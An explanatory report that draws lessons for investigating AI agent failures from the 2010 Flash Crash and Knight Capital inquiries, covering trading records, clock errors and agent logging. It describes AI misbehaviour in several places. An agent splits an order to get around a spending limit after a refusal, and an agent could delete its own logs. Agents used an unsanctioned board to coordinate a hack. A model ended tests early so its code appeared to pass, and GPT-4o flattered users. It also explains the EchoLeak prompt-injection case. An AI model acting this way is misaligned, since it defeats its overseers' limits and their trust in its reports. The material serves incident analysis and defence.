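# Lessons for AI Incident Analysis from Investigations of the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital

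## Automated trading, AI agents and the two trading failures in outline

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the failure at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 were breakdowns in US automated trading that each lasted less than an hour. In the Flash Crash, share prices across the market collapsed and recovered within minutes. In the 2012 failure, Knight bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that it did not want. Two federal regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Academics also studied the Flash Crash and sometimes disagreed with the regulators.

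These inquiries are now relevant outside finance because AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, also act quickly and with little supervision, and sometimes fail. People have only recently begun to investigate such failures. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that existing processes for reporting AI incidents rely largely on public information, which leaves out most of what an investigator would need to explain an agent's behaviour.

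### How an order book sets a price

Shares and futures are mostly traded through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price on a trading venue. Suppose the buy orders for a share look like this, and the lowest-priced sell order is at $10.01.

| Price offered | Shares wanted at this price | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 500 | 500 |
| $9.99 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| $9.98 | 400 | 2,400 |
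| $9.90 | 600 | 3,000 |
| $9.50 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Now someone sends in an order to sell 3,500 shares at whatever price is available. The venue matches it with the best buy order first and works down the table: 500 shares at $10.00, 1,500 at $9.99, 400 at $9.98, 600 at $9.90 and the last 500 at $9.50. The seller gets a little over $9.90 a share on average, but the latest price everyone sees is $9.50, a fall of 5%, with no news about the company. If new buyers offer about $10 a moment later, the price jumps back. This is a small flash crash, a very fast fall in prices followed by a fast recovery, without news that explains it.

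The seller in the example used a market order, which trades at the best prices available and, unlike a limit order, sets no worst price. With a limit of $9.98, the same seller would have sold 2,400 shares, and the other 1,100 would have waited in the book as the new lowest-priced sell order. Traders call an order marketable if it can trade at once against orders already in the book. A market order is marketable as long as there is anyone to trade with, but a limit order to sell at $10.05 is not, so it waits in the book. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that a market order is generally sure to trade but at no guaranteed price, while a limit order protects the price but may never trade.

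Stop-loss orders and stub quotes also mattered on 6 May. The common form of stop-loss order becomes a market order when the price reaches a chosen level. In the example, one set at $9.60 would start selling just when the book was nearly empty. Market makers, professional traders who keep standing orders to buy and to sell, often had to quote both prices all day. Some exchanges let them meet this duty with stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which nobody meant to use. Once every better buy order had gone, a market order to sell would trade at one cent.

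Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Nobody can observe it directly, so the regulators' staff looked at three indicators:

- the spread, which is the gap between the highest buy order and the lowest sell order (one cent before the sale in the example, 51 cents after it);
- depth, the quantity waiting in the book (4,000 shares on the buy side before, 500 after);
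- trading volume.

High trading volume can make a market look liquid when it isn't, as when a burst of 3,500 shares empties the order book. Gensler (2010), the CFTC's chairman at the time, warned in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* that high volume could have misled traders and their pre-programmed algorithms in this way on 6 May.

### Linked markets and the programs that trade on them

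A US share has many order books because it trades on many venues at once. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of the trading in its listed shares in 2005 but, according to the CFTC and SEC, 25.1% by 2009. The rest had moved to rival exchanges, about 32 "dark pools" (venues that do not publish their orders) and more than 200 brokers that matched orders in-house.

Investors can also trade the market as a whole. One way is through the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, which is an index of large US companies. The contract settles in cash according to the value of the index, so buying one is a bet that the index will rise. It trades only on CME Globex, an electronic system in Chicago, and on 6 May 2010 it made up 78% of the volume in futures on broad US share indices. Another way is through exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which usually track an index and whose own shares trade on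 exchanges like those of any company. The ETF with the ticker symbol SPY also tracks the S&P 500.

Arbitrage, which means buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive, links all these prices. If a share costs $9.97 on one venue and a buyer on another is offering $10.00, a fast trader can make three cents a share, and the trades push the two prices towards each other. The same works between instruments. When the E-mini drops and SPY has not yet followed, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY or the underlying companies' shares. On an ordinary day this keeps prices consistent, but it also spreads a fall from one order book to others, so an investigator who looks at one venue's records will see only part of what happened.

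Few people enter these orders by hand. A pension fund selling a large number of shares or futures could move the price if it placed a single order, so it uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and decides when to send them. Brokers call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders, and often use another program, a router, to pick the venue for each piece. Execution algorithms take very little effort to use. Gensler described a client choosing from a drop-down menu the trading period, the maximum share of total volume to take up and how much of the order other traders may see, and then clicking "OK".

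High-frequency traders (HFTs) are firms that trade very often by computer and hold small positions for short times. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* noted in 2014 that the term has no legal definition. Regulators worked instead from lists of typical traits: very fast programs, servers placed next to the exchange's own, large numbers of orders cancelled soon after submission, and hardly any holdings left at the end of the day. A single firm could make more than a million trades a day. In estimates that the CFTC and SEC collected, HFTs often accounted for half or more of US share volume. Many HFTs act as market makers and earn the spread, though often without a registered market maker's duty to keep quoting when prices fall. The two regulators' staff also noted that every check and filter in an HFT's code slows it down, so a firm that competes on speed has a reason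 to remove them.

### What an AI agent consists of

Ezell and colleagues use the example of a shop's customer-support agent. The agent is built around a model, a neural network trained on large amounts of data that produces text in response to text. The scaffolding is ordinary code that builds the model's inputs, runs its tools and filters its outputs. When a customer asks which replacement part to buy, the scaffolding joins the question to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and passes both to the model. The model may first write a reasoning trace, text in which it works towards an answer, and then a request to look up the customer's past orders. The scaffolding recognises the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a reply.

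The lookup is a tool, and so is a web browser, a bank account or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), so agents with tools can cause a wide range of damage. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system settings until the computer no longer worked.

An activity log records all inputs and outputs of the model, the scaffolding and the tools. In the support agent's case, the order-history service sometimes refuses a lookup because it has received too many requests, and the agent then gives generic advice. The customer might reasonably blame the model for the poor answer, but the log would show the refused lookup.

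With both an execution algorithm and an AI agent, a person sets a goal and some limits, and a program then takes many actions that nobody approves one by one. A programmer wrote the algorithm's rules and another can read them line by line, but an AI model's behaviour comes from training, so an investigator cannot find in its code why it chose one action over another. Reasoning traces help, but Ezell and colleagues caution that they do not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

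### The two failures

The **Flash Crash** took place on Thursday 6 May 2010. US shares were already down that day when they suddenly began to fall faster. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 3.9% below the previous day's close. Five minutes later it had lost another 573 points and was down 9.16%, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, told Congress the following week. Prices then recovered almost as fast, though some shares had traded at one cent. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC investigated together. Their preliminary findings are dated 18 May and their final findings 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

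Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, its automated router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), these led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions. After an investigation, the SEC (2013) announced in October 2013 that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

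### Four questions and three kinds of causal claim

An investigation of either event, or of an AI agent's failure, has four questions to answer:

1. What happened, and in what order?
2. What caused it?
3. Who is responsible?
4. What would prevent a repeat, or limit the harm from one?

Answering the second question does not necessarily settle the two after it. Suppose a courier parks a van on a steep street, pulls the handbrake and leaves the gearbox in neutral. The brake cable is badly worn because the courier's firm has skipped two services. Ten minutes later a passing lorry brushes the van, the cable gives way, and the van rolls down the hill into a shop window.

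A street camera could show the order of events to the second but still leave the cause open, because it would not show a worn cable. The lorry's touch, the cable, the gearbox and the slope all contributed. The firm that skipped the services is probably mainly responsible, even though its managers were nowhere near and the lorry driver was the last to act before the van moved. The cheapest way to protect the shop may be a row of bollards on the pavement, which nobody had a duty to install and which would only keep a van that was already rolling from reaching the window.

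Answering the second question requires three terms. The trigger is the event that set off the failure at that moment, here the lorry's touch. A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, such as the worn cable or the van being left in neutral. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as "if the courier had left the van in gear, it would have stayed where it was."

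People use counterfactuals to decide what counts as a trigger or a contributing factor, and these cause most of the difficulty. No record shows what would have happened otherwise. A camera shows what the van did, but not what it would have done in gear, so somebody has to argue for that claim from a test, a comparison or a theory of how vans behave. A counterfactual can also be true but of little use. The van would not have rolled at that moment without the lorry, but with that cable, the next knock might have had the same effect. Removing a trigger may only postpone a failure, whereas repairing a contributing factor can prevent many similar ones.

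Regulators make these distinctions too, though not always in the same words. In their preliminary findings, the CFTC and SEC discussed the cause or causes of the disruption separately from factors that may have made it worse, and from rules to prevent a recurrence. In the Congressional Research Service's later summary of the official verdict on the Flash Crash, high-frequency trading "was not the cause but may have exacerbated the crash". A contributing factor can still account for most of the harm, although a casual reader might take this summary as an acquittal. The summary also leaves open how much of the fall would have happened without high-frequency trading.

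In its order on Knight, the SEC wrote that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of a software installation could have averted the events of 1 August. That answers the fourth question more directly than the second, because the lack of a double-check is a reason nobody caught the fault that sent the orders to the exchange, rather than the fault itself. The SEC's "could have" is a weaker claim than "would have", since a second technician might also have missed the fault.

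Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division for AI agents. They describe an incident as the end of a chain of causes, in which "system factors" such as training data or scaffolding predispose an agent to fail and "contextual factors" in its task and surroundings precipitate the failure. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them, sending a user's private data to a stranger. The hidden text is a contextual factor and also the trigger, while the scaffolding's failure to screen such text is a system factor and a contributing one. The two divisions do not always match. Ezell and colleagues also class an agent's access to more tools than its task requires as contextual, but that access is a standing condition, like the worn cable, and may be present for months before something triggers a failure.

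## Collecting the records: what investigators of 6 May 2010 had and lacked

In 2010 no regulator held a full record of US share trading, so the SEC's staff had to collect records from each trading venue to work out what happened and in what order. The CFTC's staff could get almost all the data on the E-mini from one exchange. Much of what is public about this work comes from the transcript of a meeting on 24 May 2010, 18 days after the crash, where staff of both agencies described their data to an advisory committee of former regulators, economists and industry figures (SEC, 2010).

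### Tracing one sale of shares

Gregg Berman of the SEC explained to the committee how staff would trace a trade made on 6 May back to its seller. The seller might be, for example, a retired teacher who had left a stop-loss order with a broker and whose 200 shares sold at one cent each.

Records of the trades themselves were easy to get. Trades in US shares go onto a public feed, the consolidated tape, and the SEC's staff took them from Trade and Quote (TAQ), a database that the New York Stock Exchange supports. This gave them the price, time and volume of trades in more than 19 billion shares. From these they could chart when and how far each stock fell and pick out the trades at one cent, but they could not tell who had sold, with what kind of order, or why nobody had offered to pay more.

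Two companion databases held quotes, meaning the highest price anyone was offering to pay and the lowest anyone was offering to accept. One gave the best quotes in the whole market and the other gave the best quotes on each exchange. With quotes for more than 7,800 securities, staff could measure how the spread between the two prices widened and see when the best remaining offer to buy the teacher's shares was a stub quote. But quotes cover only the top of the order book, so they don't show how many buyers were waiting at slightly lower prices.

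Staff had to rebuild each exchange's order book from its log of events to measure that depth. Berman compared this to building a miniature trading floor and pretending to be an exchange for a day. The preliminary report of 18 May had referred to hundreds of millions of data points. Six days later, now considering the order books, Berman spoke of tens of billions, and the rebuilding had only just begun. Staff had no order book at all for brokers that matched orders in-house. Robert Cook, also of the SEC, mentioned emerging evidence that some large brokers of this kind had stopped filling orders, which could have affected small investors' orders like the teacher's.

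The type of order was recorded separately, in the exchanges' audit trails, which link each order or trade to an account, a time and a position in the sequence. Each exchange kept its own audit trail in its own format. Staff could use these records to learn that the teacher's order was a stop-loss order and which broker had submitted it, but they could not trace the order past the broker.

To identify a broker's customers, staff had to request "blue sheets", in which the broker lists the accounts behind its trades. These were not designed for collection on a massive scale. Each broker used its own names for customers, so one hedge fund could appear under five different names. Berman added that the blue sheets might not cover firms that placed their servers beside an exchange's own and traded through a broker's connection. Many HFTs work this way, so some of the traders the public most wanted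 to know about were among the hardest to identify.

### The futures exchange's records

The CFTC's staff told the committee that their job was easier because a single program matched all E-mini orders. The exchange's records showed the account on each side of every trade, the time to the nearest second, and a sequence number for the trade's place within that second. Staff could work out what each account bought and sold, in what order, and how its holdings changed from minute to minute. *The Flash Crash*, an academic study, later used the same records.

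The time stamps were still precise only to the second. Two trades with the same time stamp might have been 5 milliseconds apart or 900, so nobody could use these records alone to measure how fast one trader reacted to another.

Account numbers also came without names. The CFTC received the names of large traders at the end of each day, but to identify who had traded during the day, its staff had to ask the firms that handled the accounts. According to the CFTC and SEC, about 250 firms had processed E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m. Staff at first concentrated on the ten largest buyers and the ten largest sellers. They also sent "special calls", orders to hand over information about positions and trades, to more than 40 traders and to dealers in privately negotiated contracts on share indices.

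### Why trade records leave out cancelled orders

In this inquiry, "cancelled" could describe either trades or orders. After the crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., and the SEC's staff had data on these "broken" trades. A trader can also cancel an order before anyone trades against it. Trade records don't include these orders because they never became trades.

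Maureen O'Hara, a finance professor on the committee, asked whether traders had withdrawn so many orders that few were left in the order book. Berman replied that the SEC's staff had not yet analysed this. The question matters for deciding what caused a fall in price. In the previous section's example, someone sold 3,500 shares and the price fell from $10.00 to $9.50. Suppose instead that the buyers bidding $9.99, $9.98 and $9.90 withdraw their orders, and someone then sells only 600 shares. The first 500 sell for $10.00 and the last 100 for $9.50, so the price falls just as far with about a sixth as many shares sold.

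The trade record would show a sale at $10.00 and another at $9.50, and the quotes would show the best offer dropping from the first price to the second. Neither would show that buyers for 2,500 shares had withdrawn a moment earlier, though the exchange's order log would. An investigator with only the trades and quotes would probably look for the explanation in the seller's behaviour.

The CFTC could rebuild the whole order book for the E-mini. Its economist Andrei Kirilenko told O'Hara that staff were looking closely at who had cancelled orders, when and how. Such records mattered again in 2015, when US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao over E-mini orders he had cancelled.

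### How a clock error can reverse cause and effect

The share data had time stamps to the millisecond, but Berman warned that these were not precise enough to establish who moved first. A bid stamped 3.567 had not necessarily come before one stamped 3.568, because the exchanges' clocks drifted apart and messages took different times to arrive.

Suppose a large sale of E-minis in Chicago pushes the price down, and an arbitrageur responds 100 milliseconds later by selling the ETF SPY on an exchange near New York. The Chicago clock is correct, but the New York clock is 300 milliseconds slow.

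| Event | True time | Time on the venue's own clock |
|---|---|---|
| Large E-mini sale in Chicago | 2:45:10.200 | 2:45:10.200 |
| SPY sale near New York, in response | 2:45:10.300 | 2:45:10.000 |

In the merged record, the SPY sale appears 200 milliseconds before the E-mini sale, so the response looks like the cause. An investigator may conclude that trouble spread from shares to futures when it actually spread from futures to shares.

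The SEC's staff dealt with the problem by grouping events by the second. In the example, this puts both sales at 2:45:10 and leaves their order open. But grouping does not always remove a false order. If both sales had happened 200 milliseconds earlier, the SPY sale would have been stamped 2:45:09.800, and the false order would have survived. Berman suspected that this kind of error produced some of the apparent "trade-throughs" in the staff's charts, where a share seems to trade at a worse price than another venue was offering. The E-mini's sequence numbers could not correct such errors, since they ordered events only within the Chicago exchange.

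More generally, if each of two clocks may be wrong by up to *e*, their stamps establish which event came first only when they differ by more than 2*e*. Better clocks reduce *e*, but investigators can also correct for an error that they can measure. One method uses a message and its reply. New York sends a message at time *a* on its own clock, and Chicago receives it at *b* on its clock and replies at *c*. The reply reaches New York at *d*. If the message takes as long in each direction, Chicago's clock is ahead of New York's by

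$$\frac{(b-a)+(c-d)}{2}$$

Suppose a message takes 5 milliseconds each way and Chicago replies at once. New York sends its message when its slow clock reads 10.000 seconds. Chicago receives it and replies at 10.305, and the reply arrives when New York's clock reads 10.010. The formula gives (0.305 + 0.295) / 2, or 0.300 seconds, which is exactly how far New York's clock is behind Chicago's. If the two journeys take different times, the answer is off by at most half the total travel time, here 5 milliseconds. The method works after a failure only if both sides kept the timestamps of such messages.

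### What traders saw, and what they said about it

Even with accurate clocks, exchanges' records show what happened at the exchanges, not what traders saw on their screens when they acted. Many high-frequency traders buy data feeds directly from the exchanges, while others rely on the public consolidated feed. O'Hara asked how far apart the two feeds had been on 6 May, but Berman could not yet say.

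A delay of a few seconds in the public feed would have mattered. Suppose the feed runs five seconds late and the best price offered for a share drops from $30 to $28. A firm with a direct feed sees the drop and withdraws its own offers to buy. A firm on the public feed still sees $30, sends a market order to sell and gets $28 or less. In the exchange's records, the second firm seems to have sold recklessly into a falling market. To understand its decision, an investigator would need to know which feed it used and how late that feed was.

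Exchanges could misjudge each other for similar reasons. Under a rule known as "self-help", an exchange may stop sending orders to another that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Two exchanges did this to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for ETFs, shortly before 2:40 p.m. Richard Ketchum, the head of the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, noted that some exchanges reached their rivals over shared lines and others over direct ones. Arca may therefore have responded in time over a slow line. The complaining exchange could not determine this from its own log alone, since a late response looks the same whether the delay was at Arca or on the line.

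Interviews filled in some of what the records left out. An order log can show when a firm stopped offering to buy, but usually only the firm knows why. The firms interviewed for the regulators' final report named the integrity of their data as their biggest concern. Many had programs that stopped trading automatically when incoming prices looked doubtful, so a late feed could have caused buyers to stop trading as well as misled sellers.

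Such accounts need some caution, because a firm has an interest in blaming its withdrawal on bad data rather than, say, its fear of losing money. Investigators could check the time of the withdrawal against the order log, but they had to take the firm's word for the motive unless it had also recorded which of its automatic stops had triggered and why.

### How long it took, and what Congress heard

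The two agencies' staff took 12 days to produce their preliminary findings and nearly five months to finish the final report. Much of the work was data handling. By late May the CFTC alone had reviewed more than 25 gigabytes of trade data in over 307,000 files, with more to come. Ketchum, who had tried something similar for the autumn of 2008, offered the SEC's staff his "deepest sympathy" and advised them to start with very short stretches of the day instead of the whole period.

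At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 20 May, recorded in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), Senator Jim Bunning called it troubling that nobody yet understood how moves in futures and in shares were related. Schapiro replied for the SEC that a full analysis would take time. The preliminary report, issued two days earlier, included a more specific reason. Trading took place in microseconds, but the process for collecting data about it was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Schapiro told the senators that in the following week the SEC would consider a proposal for a single system to track orders across markets.

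### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC's proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), argued that regulators needed order and trade data from all markets to investigate violations and reconstruct events. It took a decade to become a working system. The SEC adopted it in July 2012 as Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to draw up a joint plan. The SEC approved that plan in November 2016 (for both dates, see SEC, 2025), and brokers began reporting in June 2020.

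The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records the origin, routing, modification, cancellation and execution of each order for shares or options in one standard format, so it includes the cancelled orders that trade records omit. Rule 613 also called for each customer to have one code, used by every broker, so that a hedge fund with accounts under five names would count as one customer.

The 2016 plan called for exchanges to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time and brokers to keep theirs within 50 milliseconds, or within one second for manually handled orders. An error of 300 milliseconds would break these rules for any automated system. By the 2*e* rule, however, timestamps from two brokers show the order of events only if they are more than 100 milliseconds apart. A signal travels between Chicago and New York in a few milliseconds, so investigators must still rely mainly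 on the exchanges' timestamps to tell which of two fast firms moved first.

The CAT does not cover futures. An investigator of another crash like that of 6 May would have far better share data than Berman had, but would still have to join it to the E-mini's records from Chicago and check whether the two sets of clocks agree.

Since brokers began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail, most of the argument about it has been over money and privacy. In 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said its costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers had to cover those costs. A federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding model that year (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, 2025), and in March 2026 the SEC approved a new one that bases fees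 on the number of shares traded.

In the same month the SEC approved a package of savings that includes shorter data retention, less processing and cuts to functions that regulators rarely use, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The company that runs the CAT had expected to save about $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. The savings from shorter retention may not be worth it in slow cases, such as that of Sarao, who was charged almost five years after the Flash Crash.

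Critics object on privacy grounds that keeping the trades and personal details of millions of investors in one database exposes them to hackers and government snooping. The American Securities Association, an industry group that led the opposition, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A lapse at the SEC involving sensitive data strengthened the critics' case, and in 2026 the SEC permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the CAT. The change removes much of what a thief would want, but an investigator who needs a name must ask the broker for it, as in 2010.

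On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the system itself. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC. Congress would fund the system, as several large exchanges and trading firms had asked, and Randall puts the intended savings at more than $100 million a year. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, with one second allowed for manual orders. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. An investigator could use those logs to estimate how far off a given clock was on the day of a failure, rather than knowing only the legal limit. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027 and has set no date for a final rule.

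## Keeping records of what an AI agent did

Investigators of the Flash Crash could rely on the exchanges to have logged every order, because an exchange has to track orders to match them. But an AI agent can work without anyone keeping a record. The companies involved choose what to log, and the evidence is often split among the company that runs the model, the business that built the scaffolding around it, and the owners of the tools it used. If none of them saved what the agent read before it failed, an investigator may never be able to find out what it read.

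### What each kind of record can reveal

Ezell and colleagues sort the information an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information, and match each item to the kinds of cause it can reveal. These causes include system factors built into the agent, contextual factors in its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. They illustrate cognitive errors with a coding assistant that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a web application. The assistant might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, or misunderstand subscriptions and bill customers only once. It might also decide to build its own card form when Stripe's is safer, or carry out a sound plan badly by leaving out error handling. The term "cognitive error" describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has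 a human-like mind.

| Class | Item | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt, logs of scaffolding components | System |
| Activity logs | User's prompt, outside information such as web pages | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, scaffolding code | System |
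| System documentation and access | Exact configuration, access to the model itself | All three, mainly through replay |
| Tool information | Version, permitted actions, access requirements, state, errors | Contextual |

Replay means running the agent again from a recorded state, with or without a change.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it flatter users. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial, caused the problem in combination. An activity log alone would not have explained this, because only someone with the change log could have formed that hypothesis. Information about an agent's tools fills other gaps. For example, the log of an agent that uses a browser may consist of screenshots, which would not show that the user had agreed to a website's data collection in an earlier session.

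The table suggests where to look first, but investigators can find some causes only by comparing two records. Ezell and colleagues mention a car dealership's agent whose system prompt instructs it to be a car salesman, and a user who then asks it to research something unrelated. They classify such conflicts between instructions as contextual, but an investigator would have to read both the system prompt and the user's prompt to spot one.

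Their list is mostly technical. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes also preserving organisational records, such as who approved a change, which risks the company had accepted and how staff were supposed to raise an alarm. Knight Capital's missing "double-check" was an organisational gap that a log of the router's inputs and outputs would not have shown.

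### What public facts leave open: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email and documents. In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user clicking anything. They reported it and Microsoft fixed it.

Ezell and colleagues could establish from the public advisories that the malicious text was in an inbox Copilot could read, and that the scaffolding blocked neither the incoming text nor the outgoing data. But they could not determine why the model obeyed. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have recognized that they came from someone else and complied anyway.

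The right repair depends on whether the model could tell the two apart. If it could not, marking outside text more clearly might help. If it could, clearer marking would probably achieve little, and the developer would have to change how the model treats such commands or remove its means of sending data out. A similar question applies to the scaffolding, where a filter might have checked the email and passed it, or there might have been no filter on that route.

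Ezell and colleagues name the records that could settle this: the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning trace, and the documentation and change logs for Microsoft's defences and its patch. Without that documentation and those logs, outsiders cannot judge whether the patch closed the whole route or only blocked emails like the one the researchers sent.

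### A record of one action

Suppose an agent restocks an office's supplies. The stock system reports that the office needs 200 toner cartridges, when it needs only 20. The agent tries to order all 200 for £6,000, but the purchasing tool rejects the order because the firm allows the agent at most £2,000 per order. The agent then places four orders for 50 cartridges each and cancels the last one. A useful record of the first successful order might look like this.

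| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Start and end | 3 November 2026, 14:02:07.412 to 14:02:07.958 UTC |
| Run and action | Run B, action 18 |
| Parent run | Run A, an agent that manages the whole office and started run B |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, system prompt version 41, link to the full input |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 100 |
| Tool call | Order 50 toner cartridges at £30 each |
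| Tool reply | Accepted as order 5531, £1,500 |
| Permission used | Office manager's account, up to £2,000 per order |
| State before | No toner on order |
| State after | 50 cartridges on order |
| Outcome | Completed |

The model's exact version matters because a product name can cover several versions. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for agent records called *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The format has separate fields for the model that a program requested ("gpt-4" in its examples) and the model that answered ("gpt-4-0613").

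Records include the sampling settings so that investigators can try to replay a run. A model produces text piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likely ones. The temperature sets how often it picks a less likely piece, and the seed is a number that starts the random draw. According to the same convention, repeating a seed only makes the same result more likely, so a single replay that differs from the original run proves little.

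Some customers cannot record these settings because they no longer control them. A developer complained on Google's forum, in *About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, that Google had removed the sampling parameters from that model's API. An investigator would then have to ask Google which values it had used.

The log should record both the tool's reply and the state afterwards, because a tool can accept an order and then fail to place it. When the reply is a web page, the log should include the text as well as the address, since the owner may later change the page. The permission field shows whose authority the agent was using. Deleting a file through an administrator's account raises different questions from deleting it through an account meant for the task.

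### Actions that were attempted, refused or undone

The supplier's invoices would show three orders for 50 cartridges. An investigator who saw only these invoices might conclude that the agent had overestimated the office's needs three times in a row, but the full sequence of events suggests otherwise.

| Action | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Looked up how much toner the office needed | Stock system replied "200" |
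| 17 | Tried to order 200 for £6,000 | Tool refused: over the limit |
| 18–21 | Ordered 50 for £1,500, four times | Supplier accepted all four |
| 22 | Cancelled the order from action 21 | Supplier accepted the cancellation |

Action 17 changed nothing outside the agent, so a record of purchases omits it, just as the trade records for 6 May 2010 omit orders that were cancelled before anyone traded against them. But the action shows that the agent was trying to buy 200 cartridges from the start and split the order only after the limit stopped it. Managers who saw only the invoices might correct the stock figure but leave in place a limit that any agent can get around with smaller orders.

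A record of a refusal should also show who or what refused. The model can decline a request, the scaffolding can block the model's action, a tool can reject it, or a person can withhold approval. If the log records only "failed", an investigator cannot tell a working safeguard from a broken connection. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing such records, advises developers in its documentation to copy the error from a failed tool call to the larger step that contains it. Someone who looks only at the larger steps can then see that one of them contains an error.

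An undone action needs two linked entries, one for the action and one for the reversal. If an order is cancelled, for example, deleting the first entry would hide that the supplier had received the order and might have started to pack it. An agent with a terminal may be able to delete log files, by accident or otherwise, so the log should be stored where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

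### Identifiers and clocks when several agents are involved

When the supplies agent contacts the supplier's sales agent, each company holds part of the record. OpenTelemetry's format links these parts through identifiers. The record of a single operation, called a span, contains its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and an identifier shared by all spans from the same request. An investigator who has every span can draw the whole episode as a tree, with the user's request at the root.

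These links can establish an order of events even when the clocks are wrong. If the supplier's clock is slow, the identifiers still show that the office's request started the supplier's operation. In 2010, Berman's staff had no such link between a sale of E-minis in Chicago and the sale of SPY it prompted.

The calling program has to send the identifiers with its request, and the other company has to keep them. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, notes that the OpenTelemetry conventions now cover sending identifiers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. But suppliers are not obliged to store the identifiers that a customer's agent sends. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and developers further down the chain, so that no single company can see them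 all.

Agents can also influence each other without sending a request. For example, one may edit a shared file that another reads an hour later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. Spans would not link a message to the agents that read it unless someone had set up the board to record this. Numbering every read and write on shared files and boards would show their order, as the E-mini's sequence numbers did for its messages, so investigators would not have to compare clocks.

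### The state of the tracing standards

OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents still have the status "Development", so their fields can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each of five successive releases up to May. One release renamed the field for the model's provider, and a later one added a count of the tokens (pieces of text) that a model uses for reasoning. An investigator who compares logs from different months may first have to convert one format to another.

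The default settings matter more to investigators. The convention requires the model's name when available and recommends recording the temperature, but recording the system prompt and the messages that go into the model is "opt-in". A developer who changes nothing gets a record of which model ran, how much text went in and out, and whether an error occurred. For an attack like EchoLeak, that record would include the time of the leak but not the email that caused it. The convention's fields for starting an agent also have no standard place for the permission the agent used or for the state before and after, so developers have to add these themselves.

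Tracing is getting easier to turn on. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's developer platform began exporting traces in the OpenTelemetry format in October 2026, as a public beta. Agents built on other frameworks may need custom work. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) says that adding tracing to each new framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

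### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the only item in the log that seems to explain why an agent acted, and it carries information that the actions lack. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to detect when a model ended software tests early to make its code appear to pass. A monitor given only the actions detected 60% of these cases, while one also given the reasoning detected 95%, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

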